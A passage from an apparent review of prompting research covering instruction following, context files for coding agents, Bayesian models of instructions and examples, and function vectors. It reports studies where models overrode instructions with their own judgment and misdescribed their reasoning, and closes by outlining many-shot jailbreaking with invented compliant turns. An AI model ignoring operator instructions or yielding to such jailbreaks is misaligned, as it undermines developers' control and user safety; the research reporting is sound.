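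Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so many of these failures are probably errors of format rather than knowledge. They also ran compressed versions of the models, which may have increased the failures. The scores of two models with 32 billion parameters varied by only about one point across the three kinds of label, so not every model has this problem. But such failures would be expensive for a company whose software accepts only the exact word "escalate".

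### Requirements that nobody states

Developers often brief a model much as they would a colleague. According to Yang and colleagues, developers start with a short prompt, expect the model to fill the gaps with common sense, and add instructions when they see something go wrong. This approach tends to miss requirements that rarely apply or whose violations are hard to spot.

To see what models do with such gaps, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o extracted requirements from published prompts and suggested others, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers checked the responses against all 20, using either a short program or a *judge model*, a language model that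 checks whether another model's response meets a given requirement. Its verdicts matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. They guessed format requirements, such as starting with a summary, most often, in 70.7% of cases. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as giving a weather warning when one is needed. For the household-goods company, a conditional requirement might be to tell customers to unplug a product if it is smoking.

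Developers aren't especially good at judging which requirements they need to write down. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when they were left unstated, so much of what developers had written was probably redundant.

Models also meet requirements less consistently when they have to guess them than when the prompt states them. The rate at which models met unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as the rate for stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the figure for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim.

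A developer who had never written "make it skimmable" would have had no warning of this, since neither the prompt nor the product's name had changed. Adding that instruction would help only partly, because "skimmable" is vague and the developer would still depend on how the model interprets it.

Yang and colleagues found that trying to fix this by stating everything causes a different problem. When a prompt stated 19 requirements together, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with others, but many of the large drops had no such explanation. For instance, GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

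It can therefore make sense to leave out requirements that the model meets anyway. An automatic search for the best set of requirements to state raised Llama's performance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The developer still has to test the requirements left out, and test them again with every new model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well cope with longer lists, but a longer list doesn't help with a requirement that nobody has thought of.

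### Instructions that go against a model's habits

A model's defaults can also interfere with an instruction. When developers train a model to act as an assistant, they mostly show it accurate answers, tidy formatting and well-commented code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user asks for something else. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, fall into eight types. In some, the user asks for code without comments, or for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. In others, the model has to get exactly five of ten easy questions wrong, or answer from a passage that wrongly names H.G. Wells as the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*.

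Judge models scored the responses and, after some adjustment, agreed with human experts about 98% of the time. The table gives some of the English scores, out of 100.

| Model | All eight types | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 76 | 83 | 68 | 79 |
| GPT-5-high | 74 | 84 | 73 | 75 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67 | 80 | 47 | 90 |
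| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54 | 80 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40 | 85 | 22 | 22 |

All six models could leave out comments, but they differed widely on the other two types. "Thinking", in which the model writes out step-by-step reasoning before its answer, helped a good deal. The non-thinking Qwen model ranked fifth of 15 on IFEval, a test of ordinary instructions about form, and at least eight places lower on this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan how to follow an odd request and catch a draft that breaks it.

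When five of the models had 32 attempts at each question, with only the best attempt counted, four of them scored near or above 90. They evidently could produce the right response but didn't do so reliably. Some of that gain is luck, since 32 attempts give a model many chances to be right by accident.

The overall score reflects other problems as well as habit. In one type of question, none of the options is correct. For example, a factory makes 36 televisions a day in one workshop and 40 in another, and the model must choose whether the total after 20 days is 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 or 1,519. The total is 1,520. A good response points out the mistake, but the prompt doesn't ask for that, so the question tests an unstated requirement. In another case, Claude 4 Opus was told to put one typing error in its first sentence, two in its second and three in its third. It had no trouble making errors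 on purpose, but it miscounted and put four in the third sentence.

Zhang and colleagues don't claim that anyone needs these responses, and they compare the questions to those in an IQ test. But milder versions are common in practice. For example, the instruction "Reply with 'escalate' or 'do not escalate' and nothing else" goes against a model's habit of explaining its answer.

### Instructions that don't suit the task

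Sometimes there is a good reason for a model not to follow an instruction. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) told models which of three kinds of reasoning to use. *Deduction* applies a general rule to a case, *induction* works out a general rule from cases, and *abduction* looks for the most likely explanation for an observation. Each question suited one of these. For example, continuing a number sequence requires induction, while choosing the most likely middle of a story from its beginning and end requires abduction. A judge model then classified the reasoning each model wrote.

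Across all the models and instructions, the results were:

| Reasoning the model used | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Suited the task, against the instruction | 43.5% |
| Followed the instruction, didn't suit the task | 18.6% |
| Did neither | 5.7% |
| Did both | 32.2% |

The last row comes entirely from prompts in which the instruction suited the task, and the first two rows can come only from prompts in which the instruction and the task conflicted. So when they conflicted and the model either followed the instruction or used the reasoning that suited the task, it did the latter about 70% of the time.

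Whether that is a failure depends on whether the instruction was a mistake. Models in this experiment had some reason to think it was. The deduction instruction stated that the model had a general rule to apply, which is false when the task is a number sequence. Models also usually did better when they ignored a bad instruction. On the deduction questions, accuracy was 20 to 40 points higher when the reasoning suited the task. But a developer may have reasons that the model can't see. If the company wants every loose cap escalated because of a lawsuit, it doesn't want the model to decide that one is probably harmless.

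How often models followed the instruction varied by family and didn't reliably rise with size. Llama-3.1-8B followed it 65.1% of the time, more than any other model, and Olmo3-7B only 39%. Turning on thinking mode made the Qwen models follow the instruction less often, whereas in the test by Zhang and colleagues it made models follow instructions more often. The two results may be compatible, because omitting paragraph breaks is unconventional but doesn't harm the answer, while using the wrong kind of reasoning often makes the answer wrong, and a model that thinks for longer has more chance to discover this.

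A model's description of its own reasoning is poor evidence that it followed an instruction about how to reason. When Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to use abduction, it wrote that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", a phrase from the prompt. It then concluded that Missoula is in Montana because that was one of the premises, which is deduction. Someone checking only for the right vocabulary would have counted the response as following the instruction.

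Linear probes inside the open models could detect which kind of reasoning the instruction had named, though this alone is weak evidence, since the words were in the prompt. The researchers found stronger evidence by adding a pattern of activity taken from responses that had followed the instruction, which raised the rate at which a model followed it by up to 29%. So in at least some cases, the model could have reasoned as the instruction asked, and the problem was that it didn't act on what it had inferred, not how the instruction was worded.

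### Long instructions for coding agents

The experiments so far use short instructions and mostly artificial tasks. Software developers write much longer ones for *coding agents*, language models that can read files, run commands and edit code. Many *repositories* (the collections of files that make up software projects) now include a context file, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent receives when it starts work. The file typically describes the project's layout, the tools to use and the conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

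Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written a context file (641 words on average) and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark whose repositories have none. Four agents attempted each task both without a context file and with one that a model had written. On the 138 new tasks, they also worked with the developers' own file. An agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests.

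| Context file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did do significantly better than those written by models.

The agents did use the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more files, and the two GPT models reasoned more. This additional work explains the extra cost. Descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner. GPT-5.1 Mini even took steps to find and reread the context file, although its text was already in the prompt.

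So the instructions changed how the agents worked without changing how often they succeeded. Part of the reason may be that the tests check whether the code works, while a developer may write a context file to get code that follows the project's conventions, which such tests largely miss. The task descriptions may also have left less for a context file to add, because many of the original ones were too vague to test and Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them with precise specifications. The agents also attempted each task only once per setting, and 2.4% of 138 tasks is about three tasks, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

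Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit context files to requirements an agent can't find elsewhere in the repository, such as unusual conventions. This fits the finding that models already meet many unstated requirements. The evidence on cost is less settled. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) mentions another 2026 study in which context files made agents more efficient, though that study didn't control for how the file's contents reached the agent. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists both Khatri's results and those of Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting. It advises developers to measure their context files' effects and to maintain the files as carefully as any other configuration.

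## How many examples an instruction is worth

An instruction and a set of in-context examples both narrow down what the task could be, so researchers can in principle measure how many examples an instruction is worth. An early attempt, *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021), compared two ways of fine-tuning models. One put each training item inside a prompt that described the task in words, and the other added a new output layer and used no prompt. On almost every task, the prompted version needed less data to reach the same accuracy, and the difference averaged hundreds of data points.

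Those data points changed the model's weights, so the household-goods company can't use the figure to work out how many in-context examples its instruction could replace. That requires a theory of how a model combines instructions and examples in a single prompt, and the best-developed one is Bayesian.

### A distribution over possible tasks

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the *prior*. Evidence then raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied this to prompts, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits it as the first to do so.

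In their theory, every training text has a hidden *concept* that shapes what comes next. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such texts well has to work out the concept from the words so far. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads it to "Polish". In symbols, with a sum where Xie and colleagues have an integral:

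p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, so the model averages their predictions, weighting each by the concept's probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability moves to the concept that fits them.

A list of examples differs from ordinary text, however, because a biography would not jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still reach the lowest possible error with enough examples, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the abrupt transitions between examples remove. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly. The proof also implies that inputs, as well as labels, carry information, which fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples with random labels still help.

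The theory was tested on small models trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts used concepts missing from training. The theory therefore explains how a model recognises a familiar task better than it explains how large models learn the meaning of arbitrary labels.

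### The escalation example in numbers

In this account, an instruction changes the prior. Suppose the company's prompt tells the model to escalate hazards, but the instruction has a 10% chance of being for the wrong task, perhaps because somebody copied it from another project. If it is for the wrong task, the hazard rule and the refund rule are equally likely. The hazard rule therefore starts with a probability of 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, which is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

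Suppose also that the company mislabels 5% of its examples, and that it adds an example to the prompt in which a customer reports a hazard but doesn't ask for a refund. The two rules give different labels for this example. The label "escalate" has a probability of 95% under the hazard rule and 5% under the refund rule, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the hazard rule by 19. The label "do not escalate" divides those odds by 19.

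| Distinguishing examples in the prompt | Probability of the hazard rule | Probability that the instruction concerns this task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| One that agrees with the instruction | 99.7% | 94% |
| One that contradicts it | 50% | 47% |
| Two that contradict it | 5% | 5% |

The company's original three examples wouldn't change any of these figures, because both rules predict their labels equally well.

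Without the instruction, the two rules would start at 50% each, and one distinguishing example that agrees with the hazard rule would raise that rule to 95%. The instruction is therefore worth exactly one such example. Making the instruction more reliable adds little, since at 99% reliability it is worth 1.8 examples. Only an instruction that is certain to be right is worth an unlimited number.

### Specificity, reliability and effective sample size

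An instruction can't help much when there are only two rules to choose between. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong analyse a richer case in their preprint of November 2026, where they describe an instruction by its *specificity* and its *reliability*. Specificity is how little the instruction leaves open when it concerns the right task. A step-by-step procedure is more specific than "write this report as an accountant", which leaves most of the job open. Reliability, p, is the probability that the instruction concerns the right task.

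A task's dimension and an instruction's specificity are hard to measure in ordinary prose, so Nguyen and colleagues used linear regression, where both are numbers. In the company's case, suppose the model has to give each message an urgency score, which is a weighted sum of five features of the message plus some random noise. The task is the list of five weights, and its *dimension*, d, is the number of weights. An in-context example shows one message's features and its score, and an instruction supplies an estimate of every weight. If those estimates have a standard deviation of τ around the true weights, the specificity is c = 1/τ². Estimates that are typically off by 0.1 have a specificity of 100.

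The value of the instruction is its *effective sample size*:

ESSₙ = n* − n

An instruction's effective sample size is n* − n, where n is the number of examples in the prompt with the instruction and n* is the number that would give the same average error without it. If an instruction with 5 examples does as well as 15 examples alone, its effective sample size is 10.

For a reliable instruction and no examples, the calculation is short. Nguyen and colleagues score predictions by squared error and scale the features and the noise to have a variance of 1. Each of the d estimated weights then adds τ² to the error, for a total of d/c. A predictor that has t examples and almost no other knowledge has an error of d/(t − d − 1), as long as t is more than d + 1. The two errors are equal when

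t = c + d + 1

If every example gave equal information about every weight, the second error would be d/t and the instruction would be worth c examples. In practice, a handful of examples may give little information about one of the weights, and making up for that takes another d + 1 examples. A reliable instruction is therefore worth about c + d + 1 examples, or about 106 when d = 5 and c = 100.

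A 10% chance that the instruction concerns the wrong task reduces this figure to 4.7. Without examples, the prompt doesn't show whether the estimates apply, so the best policy is to multiply each of them by 0.9. If the estimates are perfect whenever they apply, the error in those cases is 1% of what it would be with no information. When they don't apply, the error is 181%, because using the wrong estimates adds 81 percentage points to the 100% error of having no information. The average, weighted 90 to 10, is 19%.

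More precise estimates can't reduce that 19%, which comes almost entirely from the cases where the instruction is wrong. In general the floor is 1 − p² of the original error. Without an instruction, t examples pin down roughly t of the d weights and leave a share (d − t)/d of the error, so the two match at

t = p²d

For p = 0.9 and d = 5 this gives 4.05. The figure of 4.7 is slightly higher because the formula assumes almost no other information about the weights, while Nguyen and colleagues gave their predictor the weights' rough size. In the same setting with c = 10, even a 1% risk lowers the value of an instruction from 15.9 examples to 9.0. Squared error counts rare large mistakes heavily, so a score that counts them less would probably give a smaller drop.

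Examples change the picture because they let the model check the instruction. The table compares four instructions for the same five-weight task.

| Instruction | Worth with no other examples | Worth alongside 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specific (c = 100) and reliable | 106 | 103 |
| Specific, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Specific and reliable, but covers only three of the five weights | 3.2 | 44.0 |
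| Vague (c ≈ 0.52) and reliable | 4.7 | 0.45 |

Before the model has any examples, the instruction that may be wrong and the vague one are worth the same. A hundred examples usually confirm the doubtful instruction, which makes its precision useful, and they make the vague one redundant. The doubtful instruction's value begins to recover only after a few examples. It is still worth only 4.6 examples when the model has seen three, and 18.5 when it has seen eight. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with examples.

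Small networks trained from scratch on this problem came close to the ideal values. Each network learned from its training data how heavily to rely on instructions, and it relied on them to the same degree with new data. When networks trained only on reliable instructions were tested with 10% of the instructions wrong, adding the instruction made their predictions worse once the prompt had six or more examples. An ideal predictor that assumed every instruction was right would make the same mistake.

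### Language models with and without reasoning

Commercial models have no such training on the problem, so the prompt has to specify how precise and reliable the instruction is. Nguyen and colleagues tested six models on 200 number-estimation tasks, each with a hidden average. The prompt contains a few numbers scattered around that average with a standard deviation of 60, and the model has to predict the next one. These numbers are the in-context examples. The instruction is another sentence that gives an estimate of the hidden average and the standard deviation of that estimate.

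An estimate with a standard deviation of 60 is as informative as one listed number. At 30 it is worth four numbers, and at 10 it is worth 36, because c is now 60² divided by the square of the estimate's standard deviation. The best prediction is a weighted average:

(c × estimate + n × average of the examples) ÷ (c + n)

With an estimate of 510 and four examples that average 550, the best prediction is 530 if c = 4 and 514 if c = 36.

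The table shows each model's median effective sample size for the most precise instruction, taken over prompts with one, two and four examples. The last two columns come from variations on the test.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, precision understated | With reasoning, 10% of instructions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 11 | 4.8 |
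| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 13 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | 14 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34 | 15 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24 | 8.6 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | 8.5 | 3.2 |

Without reasoning, no model got a third of the available value from the instruction, although the prompt contained the same information. With reasoning, the first four models in the table predicted almost exactly as the ideal predictor does. Of the other two, gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies to prompts with an instruction, and Haiku 5.5 did badly when the prompt had a single example. In over a quarter of those single-example replies, Haiku 5.5 recorded no reasoning.

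Nguyen and colleagues measured the scores of 34 and 24 for Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b against the ideal predictor's learning curve because the models' own effective sample sizes were undefined. Both models stopped improving after about 32 examples, so no number of examples in the test brought their error down to what they achieved with the instruction.

A model could do well here by relying on every instruction, since the instructions that state higher precision are also more accurate. As a control, the researchers kept the accurate estimates but gave the standard deviation as 30 instead of 10. A predictor that uses this figure gives the estimate less weight than its accuracy warrants, and the ideal value falls to 13.7. The values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14, so those models were using the stated precision.

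The last variation added a warning to the prompt that the instruction had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the average could be any whole number from 100 to 999. In fact, 10% of the instructions were unrelated to the task. The ideal value falls to 5.0, and nearly all of it depends on noticing when the examples contradict the instruction. A predictor that stays 90% confident in the instruction, whatever the examples show, gets only 0.3. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched or nearly matched the ideal value with reasoning, but got about 1 without it.

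The preprint is very recent, and its main tests use small synthetic tasks. The test of the 10% warning covers only three models. A larger limitation is that, in ordinary use, almost nobody gives a standard deviation with an instruction or says how likely it is to be wrong.

Another experiment used a task somewhat closer to ordinary prompts. The models sorted messages into two folders by a rule that depended on two of six properties, such as whether the message requests a payment or concerns travel. There were 60 possible rules, and a note in plain words eliminated some of them. With two sorted messages in the prompt, a note that left only two possible rules was worth 11.4 sorted messages to an ideal predictor. With reasoning, it was worth 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol.

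A vaguer note named one of the two properties, which left 20 of the 60 rules possible. Before any examples, the note was worth nothing, because a quarter of those 20 rules put any given message in the first folder, the same fraction as among all 60. With two sorted messages, its ideal value was 1.4 examples. So some instructions contain information that a model can use only once it has examples.

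The same experiment shows how effective sample size can mislead. The specific note was worth 13.5 messages to GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, more than it was worth to the ideal predictor, but the model's error with the note was almost five times the ideal predictor's. The model learned so slowly from examples that it would have needed many of them to do as well as it did with the note, even though it used the note poorly.

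### Where models depart from the Bayesian account

The good results with reasoning depend partly on how the prompt expresses uncertainty. When Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the estimate informally, as a number "give or take" another or with a plus-or-minus sign, Haiku 5.5 often repeated the estimate. In a condition where the estimate should have had a weight of 0.20 against four examples, Haiku gave it 0.72 and 0.93 with the two wordings. Most real instructions are at least as informal as these. Neither wording specifies a probability distribution, so Haiku may have interpreted the prompt differently rather than made a mistake in combining the evidence.

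Instructions also don't specify what is true if they are wrong. In one version of the test, the prompt gave the instruction a 50% chance of being wrong and described the average in that case as unknown. GPT-6 Sol, Gemma and Qwen3.5 9B mostly kept to the stated 50%, even though the examples gave evidence one way or the other. When the prompt gave the possible averages for that case, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 adjusted their trust in the instruction from task to task about as much as the ideal predictor did. Bayes' rule requires that information, because a predictor can't judge whether the examples count against the instruction without some idea of what examples to expect if it is wrong. But a person would usually assume a plausible range of averages, and the company's model may have to do the same if its instruction is out of date.

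Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found a stronger imbalance between instructions and examples. They asked small open models to predict a coin flip. With no other information, every model favoured heads. Adding a sentence that gave the coin's probability of heads had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the sentence said that the coin always or never lands on heads. Showing the models actual flips worked far better, and three flips were enough for a large improvement, though even 100 didn't bring the models fully to the right probability.

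Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from their starting point. Their own measurements complicate this. In one test, the coin's chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through a sequence of 100 flips, and the standard rule, which counts every flip equally, didn't fit the models' predictions. A rule that discounts older flips fitted much better:

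heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip was heads

The count of tails follows the same rule. When γ = 1, past flips keep their full weight. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Since the weights of past flips add up to 1/(1 − γ), Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.88, in effect used about eight flips, and its instruction-tuned version, at 0.47, used about two. Discounting older flips makes sense if the coin may change, as it did in this test. For a fixed task, discounting discards good evidence, and the last example in the company's prompt would count for more than the first.

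Order shouldn't matter to a Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as interchangeable. Yet when Xie and colleagues rearranged the same four examples, their small model's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points, and Jiao and colleagues found that the harm from a bad example depends on its position. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply priors, cites a more formal objection, that language models violate the *martingale property*. A predictor with this property keeps the same forecast on average until it sees new data. For example, if it gives the next coin flip a 60% chance of heads, its average forecast for a later flip must also be 60%. A Bayesian predictor that treats the flips as interchangeable always has this property, so the research that *AutoElicit* cites concludes that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

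The Bayesian account is also hard to refute when nobody knows the model's prior. A model that ignores a stated coin bias may be failing to use the statement, or it may be responding rationally given a prior that such statements are usually wrong. Nguyen and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by stating the precision and reliability in the prompt, and without reasoning, their models still neglected instructions as Gupta and colleagues had found. The Bayesian account seems to work best as a standard that some models reach when they reason through a clearly stated problem, and it describes how models answer immediately much less well.

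### Turning many examples into an instruction

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) tested less artificial tasks in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*. They gave GPT-4.1 a set of 100 or 150 in-context examples for a reasoning task, each with an explanation of the answer, and had it summarise what could be learned from them in a short "cheat sheet". Later prompts contained only the sheet and two of the examples, to show the answer format. The scores are averages over eight tasks.

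| Prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples chosen for their similarity to the question, by the best of three methods | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |

Going from eight examples to the full set raised accuracy by 3.9 points, and the cheat sheet achieved about three quarters of that gain with a twentieth of the text. So on average, the sheet was worth more than six examples and fewer than 150. Honda and colleagues didn't calculate an effective sample size, and it would be hard to estimate one precisely because accuracy on some tasks dropped sharply at intermediate numbers of examples.

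They chose tasks on which many examples beat a few by more than one point. On the other reasoning tasks they tried, the extra examples added little or nothing, leaving little for a summary to capture. Sheets written by GPT-4.1 also helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on most of the tasks where it benefited from many examples, so the useful information was in the text and didn't depend on how one model reads it.

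The sheet did worst on a task in which the model must say who a pronoun refers to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence doesn't make this clear. Part of the sheet encouraged the model to use world knowledge, so when a sentence mentioned a meeting at "their office", the model would assume the office was the director's, because people usually go to a director's office. When the researchers deleted that advice and told the model not to use world knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. They could find the fault by reading the sheet, which is much harder to do with a list of 150 examples.

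## How models combine instructions and examples

Most prompts used in practice contain both an instruction and some kind of example, which the model has to combine into a single answer. Researchers have used two methods to study how models do this. Some look inside the model to see whether the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" triggers the same process as a list of countries and capitals. Others write an instruction that conflicts with the rest of the prompt and record which one the model follows.

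### Function vectors

A model predicts its answer at the last token of the prompt, so information about the task from the examples has to reach that token through the model's attention heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry this information. Their procedure has five steps, described here for the task of giving a word's opposite.

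1. Collect prompts that pair words with their opposites and that the model answers correctly. Record what each head outputs at the last token, and average this over the prompts.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers, so that the pairs no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer.
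4. Average each head's scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task.

In symbols, the score in step 3 is:

score = p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

The sum in step 5 is the task's *function vector*, a pattern of internal activity that makes the model perform the task when added to its activity on another prompt. The researchers tested the vectors by adding them about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracy on six simple tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French.

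| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The models did fairly well on shuffled examples even without the vector, as the earlier experiments with random labels would suggest.

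The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers computation in later layers rather than containing the answers itself.

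The method has limits. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* covers simple tasks, mostly with one-word answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the vectors tend to work only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. It also reports that attempts to get them to work without examples failed on Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Vectors from instructions

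Todd and colleagues took their vectors only from examples. Davidson and colleagues adapted the procedure to instructions, using 50 of the same datasets, to test whether instructions and examples produce the same representation of a task.

A large Llama model wrote many instructions for each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they made uninformative prompts by replacing the instruction with text of similar length and probability. The replacement was a random string of tokens, a fragment of an encyclopedia article or an instruction for a different task. Replacements for "Create an opposing term" included "The adult cattle egret" and "Provide the plural version".

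In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no instruction or examples.

Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 highest-scoring heads for examples in two Llama models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The two lists shared 7 heads in each version of the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 in each version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each of these models has more than 600 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The overlap is therefore larger than expected by chance, but most of the top heads for examples are not among the top heads for instructions.

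The example heads also had higher scores than the instruction heads, which suggests that interpreting an instruction involves more of a model's heads. A list of 20 heads would then capture less of that process, so the true overlap could be larger or smaller than the overlap between the lists.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the instruction heads' activity on example prompts and the example heads' activity on instruction prompts. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less with the instruction heads. These heads therefore seem to play a minor part in handling examples, and a larger one than the example heads play in handling instructions.

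Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. In some models and tests, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both, so part of the gain may come from a larger change to the model's activity in the same direction. Each vector may also contain information that the other lacks, which would explain why prompts with both an instruction and examples often work best. Davidson and colleagues do not determine how much of the gain comes from the larger change.

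The separate lists of heads are better evidence that models process the two forms differently, but they don't show that a model never arrives at a common representation. Among the heads on both lists, instructions and examples produced more similar activity in later layers, and a common representation could form outside what this method measures. The researchers also left out a few classification tasks in which a short instruction doesn't make the answer format clear. Sorting customer messages could easily be such a task.

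If the difference holds up, a detector that monitors a model's internal activity might miss a task requested in words if it was built to recognise that task when it is given through examples.

Instruction vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in base models. But some base models performed much better when the researchers added a vector from the same model's tuned version. Three of them came close to the accuracy their tuned versions reached with the same vector. These three could evidently do the tasks already but were bad at working out from an instruction which one to do. The Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing.

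### How single examples add up

The vectors so far are averages over many prompts. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues extracted one from a single prompt and asked what each example contributes to it. They measured an example's own vector by blocking the last token's access to all the other examples. The vector for the whole prompt turned out to be close to a weighted sum:

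v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the vector from the first example and w₁ is its weight. The weights depend on position and are the same for every prompt in a batch, so the researchers couldn't fit them to each prompt separately. The weighted sum still accounted for at least 87% of the variation in the real vectors, and adding it to a prompt without examples had most of the effect of adding the real vectors.

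A model can also use earlier examples when it processes later ones. To study this effect, Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. The pair "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "buy → bought" fits only the past-tense task. The household-goods company faces the same ambiguity in messages that both report a hazard and ask for a refund.

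In one test, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the attention from the heads that form the function vector in the unaltered model, but only 32% when the researchers blocked the examples from influencing one another. In a further experiment, the researchers separated where the heads direct their attention from the information they copy. They found that the examples' influence on one another improved the vector mainly by redirecting attention.

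If this carries over to longer texts, a single refund request labelled "do not escalate" should influence the model more than the average example in the company's prompt. But a mislabelled message can be just as distinctive as a correct one. It also adds its own vector to the sum, which may partly explain why a single bad example does so much harm in Jiao and colleagues' results. Most of the main results come from a model with about 2 billion parameters, and all the tasks were short mappings such as translating a word or changing a verb's tense.

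### Examples nobody chose

Instructions and examples often conflict unintentionally, particularly in long conversations. A chat model's prompt for each new reply includes the conversation so far, and each earlier message and reply has the same layout as an in-context example. Nobody chose those replies as examples, but the model can continue their pattern. If an assistant is told to keep its answers short but its first three are long, the prompt for the fourth contains three examples of long answers.

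Some attackers exploit this. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, they fill a prompt with invented turns, sometimes hundreds, in which the assistant complies with harmful requests.

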